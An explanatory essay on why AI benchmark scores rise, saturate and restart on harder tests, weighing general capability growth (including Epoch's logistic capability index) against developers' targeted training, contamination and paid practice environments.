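# Stair-stepping in AI benchmarks: what it shows when tests are beaten one step at a time

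## How benchmarks work and how they have fallen in sequence

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Since about 2018, most of the best-known benchmarks for language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply) have followed the same pattern. Scores start low and rise with successive models until the best ones score about the same. Researchers then publish a harder test, and scores start low again. "Stair-stepping" is a convenient description of this pattern, not an established technical term. People disagree about what the pattern means.

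### One question and its score

COPA, short for Choice of Plausible Alternatives, is a benchmark about cause and effect. One question gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks for the cause. The two choices are that the sun was rising, which is correct, and that the grass was cut. The test has 500 questions and the score is the percentage answered correctly, so guessing earns about 50%. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported scores of 70.6% for Google's language model BERT and 100% for human crowd workers. BERT had therefore covered only about two fifths of the distance from guessing to a perfect score.

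A short program can mark a two-way choice, but open answers need a more complex system. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses a second language model to judge whether an open answer matches the reference answer, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It generally gives the model being tested credit only for what it produces on a single attempt. Tasks that involve acting, such as writing and running code, also need a harness, which is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory during a test.

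These arrangements can change a score considerably. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' own documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% on the academic test Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 52.2% with them. How refusals are counted can matter even more. The testing company Vals AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on a set of science questions when another model answered the ones Fable 5 declined. The figure was 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. A score therefore depends on the harness and the marking rule as well as the model, but headlines usually name only the model.

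### Training, and keeping the questions out of it

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text, without labelled answers. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and training makes attempts like the highly rated ones more likely.

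In 2019, it was normal to fine-tune a model on a benchmark's own training material. COPA came with 400 training questions, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task they tested. Artificial Analysis and other testers now commonly give the questions to a finished general-purpose model with instructions but no worked examples. This method makes it harder for an outsider to know what relevant training the model has already had, even though it looks like a purer test.

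Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because pretraining text comes largely from the web, where people post benchmarks. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. The usual defence is a private test set, whose questions the test's makers keep from the public and, as far as possible, from model developers. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of language tests, used an early and partial version of this defence. It withheld the answers to several of its tests, but not the questions, and entrants uploaded their systems' output to a website for scoring. Its successor, SuperGLUE, also limited entrants to two submissions a day and six a month, because anyone who can submit without limit can tune a system to the hidden answers. The practice has since spread.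 When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its composite index of model ability in October 2026, evaluations with private questions or held-out answers made up 60% of it.

Research groups use benchmark scores as a common measure of whether a new method beats an old one. Companies also publish them in launch announcements, where customers, investors and journalists can compare products. No rule requires a company to report the same tests each time, and the selection changes between announcements.

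### The climb and the succession

Stair-stepping takes two forms. In a climb, successive models each gain part of the remaining distance to the top of a single benchmark. In a succession, a harder test replaces one that models have beaten, and a new climb begins. A climb ends in saturation, when the top models score near the benchmark's ceiling and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. Researchers have proposed statistical measures of how well a test separates the top models. Scores can stay near the halfway point for years without the benchmark being saturated. A benchmark could also saturate without stair-stepping if one model jumped from the bottom to the top.

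Scores on new benchmarks start low partly by design. To build SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues collected about 30 proposed tasks and tested both BERT and human volunteers or paid workers on those that met their other criteria. They removed tasks that BERT found too easy or that people could not do without extensive training, which left eight. In 2026, Artificial Analysis similarly filtered CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems. It dropped the 30 that seven frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) had solved in all five attempts, and kept the other 40 for its index. When makers select questions that current models get wrong, those models will score badly on the test, whatever their ability in the subject as a whole.

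### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

GLUE appeared in April 2018. It combined nine tasks on English sentences, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another, and averaged the results into one score. The strongest early system with no pretraining beyond single words scored 63.7. A system based on ELMo, an early pretrained model, scored 66.5, OpenAI's first GPT scored 72.8, and BERT scored 80.2. By early July 2019, about fifteen months after GLUE appeared, the best score was 88.4, above the 87.1 that Wang and colleagues give for non-experts.

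After models had passed people on GLUE's average score, they still trailed on its separate diagnostic set, in which experts had written sentence pairs to test negation, quantifiers and other points of logic. Models scored 0.42 and people 0.80, on a scale where 0 is uninformed guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores on the nine main tasks also rose for different reasons. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from about 56%, close to chance, to 86.3%, and Wang and colleagues list it among the tasks that gained most from what models had learned elsewhere. On a pronoun puzzle, many entrants had given up and submitted the most common answer every time. Accuracy rose to 90.4% after several groups found a way to generate extra training examples for that kind of puzzle.

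SuperGLUE followed in May 2019. The best BERT-based system its makers tested averaged 71.5, against 89.8 for people, and the makers expected the gaps to be hard to close. About twenty months later, in January 2021, a version of DeBERTa, a Microsoft model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), passed the human average. The revised text of *DeBERTa* (2020) calls this a milestone toward general AI but adds that the model was still nowhere near human-level understanding of language.

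Much of the popular picture of falling benchmarks comes from charts that Douwe Kiela and colleagues drew in 2021 and updated in 2023 for the company Contextual AI. They put different tests on one scale with the formula

(score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|

so that every benchmark begins at −1 and crosses 0 when a model matches people. With the ELMo system's 66.5 as GLUE's starting point, BERT comes out at about −0.33 and the leader of July 2019 at about +0.06. Kiela and colleagues wrote that GLUE saturated within a year and SuperGLUE even faster. The dates above do not bear that out: GLUE lasted somewhat more than a year, and its replacement lasted longer than it did.

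The next tests moved from everyday English to academic knowledge. MMLU, published in 2021, asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Models were scoring above 90% on it by the time researchers were designing Humanity's Last Exam, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal version of the paper on that exam, gives this as the reason a new test was needed. GPQA, from 2023, has 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search would not settle them. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI credited it with "remarkable staying power" but judged it "clearly saturated" by May 2026. A month later, Vals AI recorded a score of 93.18% for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA's Diamond subset, which ranked second.

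Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) released *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. According to Scale AI, a data company that helped to create the test, nearly 1,000 subject experts wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) describes one question that asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports, and another that asks for a translation of Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. The test's creators published 2,500 questions and kept others private to check for models that were overfitted to the public ones.

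When Humanity's Last Exam launched, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. The following month, McKenna (2025) reported the first large step, to 26%, in *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam*. Deep research searches the web as it works, so the jump reflects both a better model and a better harness. The exam's makers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) put the record on 12 February 2026 at 48.4%, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, and human experts at around 90% in their own fields. By that count, models narrowly missed the 50% mark. In June 2026, R&D World listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them.

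In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, which publishes a prominent ranking of models, replaced the exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the questions are a different selection. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Both models scored 78% on reasoning, but Opus 5.5 scored 58% on knowledge and Astra 50%. The leading models have therefore made substantial progress on the exam but have not saturated it, and they lose most of their points on obscure facts.

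### How common the pattern is

Five famous tests could be a biased sample, since people remember the ones that fell dramatically. Other fields also have successions of tests, such as the SWE-bench series in programming and the ARC-AGI series in abstract puzzles. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) covers more tests, using the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models on 52 benchmarks. It counts a benchmark as passed once any model reached 80% accuracy. By that standard, models had passed 27 of the 52.

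Deveci and Ataman conclude that models had passed nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025. Their own figures, sorted by year of release, support something a little weaker:

| Year of release | Benchmarks in the survey | Passed | Not passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 2025 | 18 | 3 | 15 |

Models had passed 24 of the 34 benchmarks from before 2025. They had passed all but two of those from 2023 and earlier, and both exceptions test video understanding. Older benchmarks were still far more likely to have been passed. Deveci and Ataman thought it likely that models would pass many of the remaining tests within a year or two, and models have passed some recent ones quickly. On BrowseComp, a 2025 test of persistent web research, Mythos 5 had reached 88% by June 2026.

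The 80% line is a convention, and crossing it does not mean a benchmark is saturated. This 2025 survey lists GPQA Diamond as passed, months before Epoch AI declared GPQA saturated. The survey also covers only tests that three companies chose to report. Deveci and Ataman found that once a company's models do well on a benchmark, the company tends to mention that benchmark less often in later announcements or drop it. The tests in public view at any moment are therefore mostly ones on which scores can still rise, which makes the staircase look more regular than it would with a fixed set of tests.

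According to the survey, a model that improves on one benchmark generally improves on others of the same type, as one would expect if the tests measure the same underlying ability. Yet scores often drop again on a new and harder benchmark of that type. Deveci and Ataman suggest that the new test may simply be more difficult, or that contamination may have inflated scores on the old one. They say that in general nobody knows how much of saturation is due to each.

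That uncertainty leaves room for three readings of the staircase. The first is that general capability is growing and each benchmark measures part of the growth. General capability here means whatever ability makes a system do well across many different tasks, including ones it was not prepared for. The second is that developers achieve each step separately through targeted training, which is training they choose because it raises scores on a known test or type of test. The third is that the steps come from the way people select, build, score and retire benchmarks, which would make almost any course of progress look like a staircase.

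## The view that the steps add up to general ability

On the first reading, general capability grows fairly steadily, and the staircase comes from the limited range of each test. Models of different ability get about the same score on a benchmark that is much too hard or much too easy for them, either near zero or near the top. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, points out that a test can compare models only while their scores are between these extremes, and that models now improve so fast that they don't stay there long. On this reading, a saturated benchmark is no cause for alarm, because it measured one stretch of the growth and a harder benchmark measures the next.

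### Why many tests rise together

Developers can improve a model without targeting any particular benchmark by making it larger, training it on more text, or using more computing power to train it. According to the argument from scaling, if scores in physics, translation and common sense all rise when a developer trains a bigger model in the same way, a simple explanation is that the bigger model is better at something all of those tests require.

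The cleanest evidence comes from model families, in which a developer uses the same data and algorithms at several sizes. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They found that within a family, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same amount to this score. They also cite earlier work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a few components account for much of the variation in benchmark scores and grow with compute in the same way within certain families. The evidence from families is narrow, however, because Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three, all older Llama models from Meta.

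A second argument is that models do well on tests their developers cannot have seen. In MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI built with the evaluation organisation METR, a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without the source code. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who led the work at Epoch AI, expected it to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before he released it. The original version of one program they rebuilt has about 16,000 lines of code, and Adamczewski guesses that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to rebuild it without AI help.

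FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 programming tasks that the company Cognition keeps private, is a similar case. On 27 October 2026, the day it came out, Artificial Analysis published a score of 46% for Claude Opus 5.5, counting only changes that the software's maintainers would accept. Memorised answers cannot explain results like these, but practice on the same kind of task could, since developers train their models intensively for programming.

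Models also tend to beat benchmarks in groups. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, describes three waves. Around the time of GPT-4, models could do most of the easier question-answering tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then saturated several mathematics tests. More recently, coding agents saturated programming benchmarks whose makers had expected them to be hard. When models beat several tests at once, the natural explanation is a common cause. But OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, saturated some mathematics benchmarks while making a large jump on the science questions of GPQA that still left room for another year or so of progress. If general capability is growing, it does not grow at the same rate in every subject.

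### How steady growth produces a staircase

Ho and colleagues put the relation between ability and scores into a formula. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores on it rise as capability increases. The predicted score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The score flattens out near 0% for much weaker models and near 100% for much stronger ones, so the graph is an S-shaped logistic curve. The formula resembles those of item response theory, a branch of statistics that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

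Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, but the first has a difficulty of 0 and the second a difficulty of 4. As capability rises at a constant rate, the scores are as follows.

| Capability (C) | Score on the first benchmark (D = 0) | Score on the second benchmark (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

As capability rises from −2 to 2, the score on the first test climbs from 12% to 88%, while the score on the second stays low. Researchers might then reasonably decide that the first test is nearly saturated and switch to the second. The model that scored 88% on the first test scores 12% on the second, and over the next four units of capability, scores climb from 12% to 88% again. Anyone who follows only the current test sees scores rise, drop sharply and rise again, although capability has grown at the same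 pace throughout.

The curve also makes progress seem to slow near the top. Going from 0 to 1 in capability adds 23 percentage points on the first benchmark, but going from 2 to 3 adds only 7. A flattening score is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is flattening.

The example shows that steady general growth is enough to produce a staircase. But other causes could produce one too, and the shape of the scores on a single pair of tests isn't enough to identify the cause.

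### How overlapping tests fix the scale

Researchers can see scores, but not a model's capability (C) or a benchmark's difficulty (D). They cannot separate the two using one benchmark alone, because a low score may mean a weak model or a hard test. Adding 5 to every C and every D would leave every prediction unchanged.

Models that have taken several tests provide the missing link. The formula can be turned round to read

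ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = a(C − D)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Keep both slopes at 1 for the moment, and suppose that one model scores 88% on an old test and 12% on a new one. The left-hand side comes to about 2 for the old test and −2 for the new one. The model is thus 2 units above the old test and 2 units below the new one, which puts the tests 4 units apart. Now take a model from years ago that took only the old test and scored 50%, and a recent one that took only the new test and also scored 50%. Each is level with its own test, so the recent model is 4 units more capable, even though the two have no test in common.

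Slopes come from pairs of models scored on the same two tests. The gap in capability between two models is the same whichever test is used, so if the left-hand side differs by 2 between them on the old test and by 1 on the new test, the new test must have half the slope. This method gives only relative values, so Ho and colleagues set the scale's starting point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

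No set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fits every real score exactly, so a computer searches for the set that minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out models with three scores or fewer, because these add little information about how the benchmarks relate to one another.

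### What the joined scale shows

The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5, at 2.09, to GPT-5, at 2.65. A gain of this size would raise a model's score from 50% to 63% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Ho and colleagues did not give the fitting procedure each model's release date or compute, so they did not build in the roughly straight upward trend. This makes the trend the best single piece of evidence that the steps add up to general ability.

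Estimated difficulty also rises with the benchmarks' release dates. The same models score worse on the newer tests, so the claim that each replacement tends to be harder than the last doesn't rest only on what the tests' makers say. How much harder is less certain. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty figures for the newest and hardest tests are probably too high, because few models have yet done well on them. The curve is flat at the bottom, so a score near zero shows that a test is far above a model's ability but not how far.

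#### Less compute for the same capability

Having one scale for many years of models allowed Ho and colleagues to ask how much of the growth comes from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. They wrote capability as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the return on extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. Within a family the methods stay the same, so differences between its members reveal k. The three Llama families gave an average of 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units. Holding k at that value, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. (They excluded distilled models, which learn partly from the output of a larger model and so conceal some of the compute behind them.)

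If b rises by 0.297, ln(F) can fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, without any loss of capability. Since exp(1.77) is about 6, each year developers needed about a sixth of the previous year's compute to reach the same level. A little over half of the 0.55 units a year came from better methods, and the rest from larger runs.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates across the three families range from 1, which would mean no saving, to 50. Much of the spread comes from the Llama 3.1 models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why those models gave such a different value of k. Another difficulty is that b includes everything compute does not account for, so training data that closely resembled the benchmarks would be counted as better methods.

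#### Looking for an acceleration

Some researchers expect AI systems to speed up AI research itself, and a scale with no upper limit could help to reveal this. To test this, Ho and colleagues simulated capability suddenly growing twice as fast while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. They generated model scores with random noise, then tried to detect the change from the scores alone. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, and counted this as an acceleration if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first.

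With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, the procedure detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise made the most difference: raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. When Ho and colleagues ran the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time. A signal of this kind is a reason to investigate, and they recommend using it only alongside other evidence.

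On the actual record, the procedure placed a break in April 2024. Growth rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, which is 1.95 times as fast and just short of the twofold threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later reported a 90% acceleration in the same month and noted that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, also began to lengthen faster during 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely. The yearly figure of 0.55 therefore probably averages a slower period and a faster one, so "steady" growth is at best an approximation.

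### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Progress Index

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The units differ from those in the 2025 paper because Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI says that a gap of 8 points, for instance, is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

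Before fitting the model, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero, the same correction that put BERT two fifths of the way up COPA. It also adjusts for known errors in a test. The first version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of its problems outside the top tier, so Epoch AI treats 57% as a perfect score. A raw score of 40% then becomes about 70%.

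The fitting method has also changed. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a switch to Bayesian statistics, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best estimate. The logistic formula has not changed.

Slopes help explain why some benchmarks last much longer than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

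Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154 on Epoch AI's scale. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch AI refits the scale from time to time, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest growth of around 20 points a year. At that rate, the climb from 20% to 80% would take about eight months on ARC-AGI and 21 months on WeirdML, so the same growth in capability would seem much more sudden on ARC-AGI.

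Artificial Analysis introduced a second joined scale, the Progress Index, in October 2026. Its better-known Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine current tests, some of which the company replaces with each new version. This keeps the index difficult, but means its scores cannot be compared with those from earlier versions. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard of AI trends, had to switch from the Intelligence Index to the ECI in November 2026. It explains that the new version of the Intelligence Index covered only the newest models and could no longer show the race since 2023.

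The Progress Index is meant to fill this gap. Artificial Analysis estimates it with item response theory to compare models released years apart. The company uses the index to chart progress over time and to track the cost of obtaining a given level of capability.

A second scale is a useful check on the first, because a different organisation runs the tests and chooses which to include. But the two scales are not fully independent. Both use the same branch of statistics, and both include versions of Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. A fault in one of those tests could affect both scales.

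### Who holds the view, and how firmly

Epoch AI supports this view most explicitly. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* compares the index to an IQ test and describes its target as a broad ability useful across many tasks. Google DeepMind funded the original research, and two of its employees, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, are among the five authors. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* likewise defines the Progress Index as an estimate of "general capability".

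Burnham goes further than most in defending saturated tests. He thinks a benchmark is worth having even if models have already mastered it on the day of its release, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. He also calls the present a golden age of benchmarking, because there is more to measure in more capable models.

These supporters claim less than the IQ comparison suggests. Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures what a model can do. They use one because it is the simplest approach and predicts most scores well, though this doesn't settle whether one factor explains the scores. They also don't claim that the newest models can do everything people can. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI, which makes it doubtful that one scale of difficulty fits both.

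### What a joined scale inherits

Epoch AI concedes that its index inherits most of the faults of its component benchmarks. The tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack the complications of real work. Some contain undiscovered errors, which no one can correct for. Scores depend on the harness and on how much compute a model may use while answering. Epoch AI uses each model's best result on each test to capture the most it can do, which may differ from what ordinary users get.

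Combining benchmarks into one scale introduces some faults. The method uses each benchmark's overall score, not the answers to individual questions, so arbitrarily dividing one benchmark into two would make it count twice without adding any information. Perfect scores are another problem, because a score of 100% implies infinite capability under the logistic formula. Epoch AI therefore enters such scores as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice influences the results. It could do so because, under the formula, a score of 99.9% puts a model about 6.9 units above a test with a slope of 1, while 99% puts it only 4.6 units above. Similar doubts about the units apply to every scale of this type.

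The most serious concession is that developers can train for the tests. If a company prepares a model for one benchmark, the model's score there is visibly higher than its other scores predict. Preparation for many benchmarks at once is harder to detect, because all the scores rise together and the procedure that joins the tests counts the rise as capability.

Models with openly available weights (their parameters) may be an example. Epoch AI estimates that they have been about four months behind the best closed models on the ECI since January 2026. It also says there is some evidence that developers of open models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case the ECI understates the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on eight private ones. The comparison rests on only about 110 data points,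 and private tests may differ from public ones in other ways, but preparation for the public tests would produce a larger lag on the private ones.

Inflated scores can also distort the distances between models on a joined scale without changing their order. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built such a scale to measure how fast AI services are getting cheaper after adjusting for quality. Leaving out the benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of the models, with an agreement of 0.998, but it changed the estimated rate of price decline by 0.49 log points a year, which is large compared with the main estimate of 0.73. The yearly trend, the saving in compute and the search for an acceleration all depend on the distances, so they are more exposed to contamination than the ranking that most readers look at.

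## The view that each step is bought separately

Epoch AI treats training for the tests as a source of error in an index of general capability. A sceptic can treat it as the main cause of the stair-step pattern. On this view, developers work out what scores well on a prominent test, obtain similar practice material, and train their models until the score rises. When another test becomes prominent, they start again. The models really can do the tasks, but each gain stays close to the practice material, so the steps produce a long list of separate skills.

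The argument has three premises: developers can see what earns marks, they can obtain similar tasks to train on, and this training can raise the score without improving much else. Good evidence supports the first two, and most of the disagreement is about the third.

### Why a target stops being a good measure

Benchmark makers have to say what a test covers, or nobody would know what a score means. They usually also publish the scoring rule and some sample questions. Even with a private test such as FrontierCode, developers know that the tasks involve programming and that a good answer is a change the software's maintainers would accept.

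Goodhart's law, in its usual wording, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about British monetary policy in the 1970s. A benchmark score is a useful sign of ability as long as nobody has tried to raise it directly, because a model that answers hard chemistry questions probably does so using skills that also help it elsewhere. Once the score matters commercially, developers tend to look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not involve the ability at all.

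Suppose a company launches a model and reports its scores on three of thirty tests. A month of general improvement would raise all thirty scores by one point, while a month of targeted training would raise one of the reported scores by six. The general work improves the model far more, but it adds only three points to the announcement, compared with six from the targeted work. The company could choose the targeted work without deceiving anyone, and a reader of the announcement could not tell which it had chosen.

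In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list optimisation pressure, along with contamination and saturation, as a reason why benchmarks degrade quickly. They say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. That speed does not favour the view that each step is bought separately, because rapid general progress would also saturate tests quickly.

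### Preparing a model without cheating

Developers can often prepare a model for a test knowing only the type of task it contains. Researchers call this training on the test task, and developers can do it at every stage of building a model. It is a weaker form of preparation than contamination, which is training on the test's own questions.

#### Choosing what the model reads

A developer has far more text than it wants to use for pretraining, so it has to select. It can train small trial models on different selections and keep the selection that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, called benchmark-targeted ranking. The developer converts benchmark examples and a sample of documents into lists of numbers, which it uses to score each sampled document by its similarity to the examples. It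 then trains a small classifier to predict those scores for billions of other documents, and keeps the documents with the highest predicted scores.

One set-up used more than 14,000 benchmark examples to select training documents. To rank in the top tenth overall, a document had to be among the closest 0.002% to at least one example. The model is then trained on text that resembles the tests, even if it is never trained on the tests themselves.

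#### Fine-tuning on the task type

Developers no longer depend on the practice questions that come with a benchmark. They can write or buy their own, or have a model generate them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that supply them, and describe a method used for tasks that involve several actions. A model attempts the task, and the developer saves a successful attempt as a worked example for later training. This needs only one good solution per task. A startup founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the leaders tend to prefer this method because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

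*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) shows how developers can check such material for test questions. The paper compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrased tasks. This kind of check makes it less likely that a model has memorised answers, but it does little to show how much of a gain comes from practising the same type of work.

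#### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader can score a model's attempts, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running a program to see whether it works. No person needs to mark the attempts, so the model can practise on a very large scale.

Developers started with mathematics and programming because their answers are easy to check, which also makes them convenient benchmarks. A training grader does the same job as a benchmark's scoring rule, so developers can build practice tasks in the style of almost any test that a computer can mark. In Barber and Denain's example, a model must fix a bug in existing software so that a set of checks passes, much as in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They also mention that the company Prime Intellect has offered to pay people who build training tasks, including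 some based on prominent benchmarks.

Training of this kind also moves in steps, because developers retire practice tasks for much the same reason that researchers retire benchmarks. If a model's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, there is no difference between them for it to learn from. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70% and moving on to harder ones.

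This stage can account for a large share of progress. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the AI and chip industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and its GPT-5 models on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. The firm attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains entirely to post-training, the training that follows pretraining. If that is right, each flagship improved on the last mostly through practice. But practice on one kind of task may have helped with others. OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and programming problems, and o1 also made a large jump on GPQA's science questions.

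### The market for practice environments

For work that involves using software, developers need an environment, a simulated setting where a model can act and see the results, rather than just questions and answers. Barber and Denain describe one with a copy of a spreadsheet program. In one task, the model might have to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks.

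Specialist companies now build environments to order. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, while one interviewee put the price of a high-quality copy of a product as complex as the messaging service Slack at about $300,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much. Developers can also test models in these environments, but an employee at one startup estimated that requests for training were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking.

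The market has grown quickly. The Information reported that annualised revenue at Fleet, which sells copies of workplace software for training, rose from $1 million to more than $60 million in less than a year. Stanciuc wrote in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (2026) that in October 2026 the training company micro1 announced plans to spend $1 billion on company data for building practice environments. Plato pays professionals in fields such as accounting and healthcare administration to recreate their jobs so that developers can train and test models on them.

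Any one developer's spending is harder to establish. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three to five times into 2026, which would still be under $500 million. Both figures are small compared with the cost of computing power. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

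#### From a failed test to a training product

The clearest example of buying a step is Halluminate, a nine-person company that specialises in finance. It tests models to find where they fail, then builds environments aimed at those failures. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a benchmark the company released in August 2026, with 88 tasks based on real private-equity deals. One task asks a model to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings, while the terms of the deal keep changing. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51% on the benchmark. Models left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on instructions that had since been replaced.

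Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that four of the top five American developers of closed models are paying customers. If their next models score much higher on the benchmark, the public will see AI getting better at finance, though the developers may have bought practice on the exact mistakes it revealed. The models would still have improved, but this would be weak evidence of progress in law or medicine.

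Wu also estimates that his company's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training. At that rate, they would be eight to sixteen times as complex after two years. Scores may therefore keep rising on increasingly difficult tests partly because the training material is also getting harder.

Some companies sell both training material and tests. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce both, raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that its work for AI developers and for other businesses relies on the same network of experts and the same evaluation methods. This arrangement makes it likely that the training material and the tests reflect similar ideas of good work, even if no test questions leak into training.

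#### Whether varied practice becomes general skill

Developers' spending on targeted practice does not show that the benefits stay within the tasks they paid for. People who hold the general-capability view can reply that training on enough varied tasks is a way to produce general capability. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that models trained on many kinds of checkable problems spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning. A habit such as checking intermediate results could help with accounting as well as algebra.

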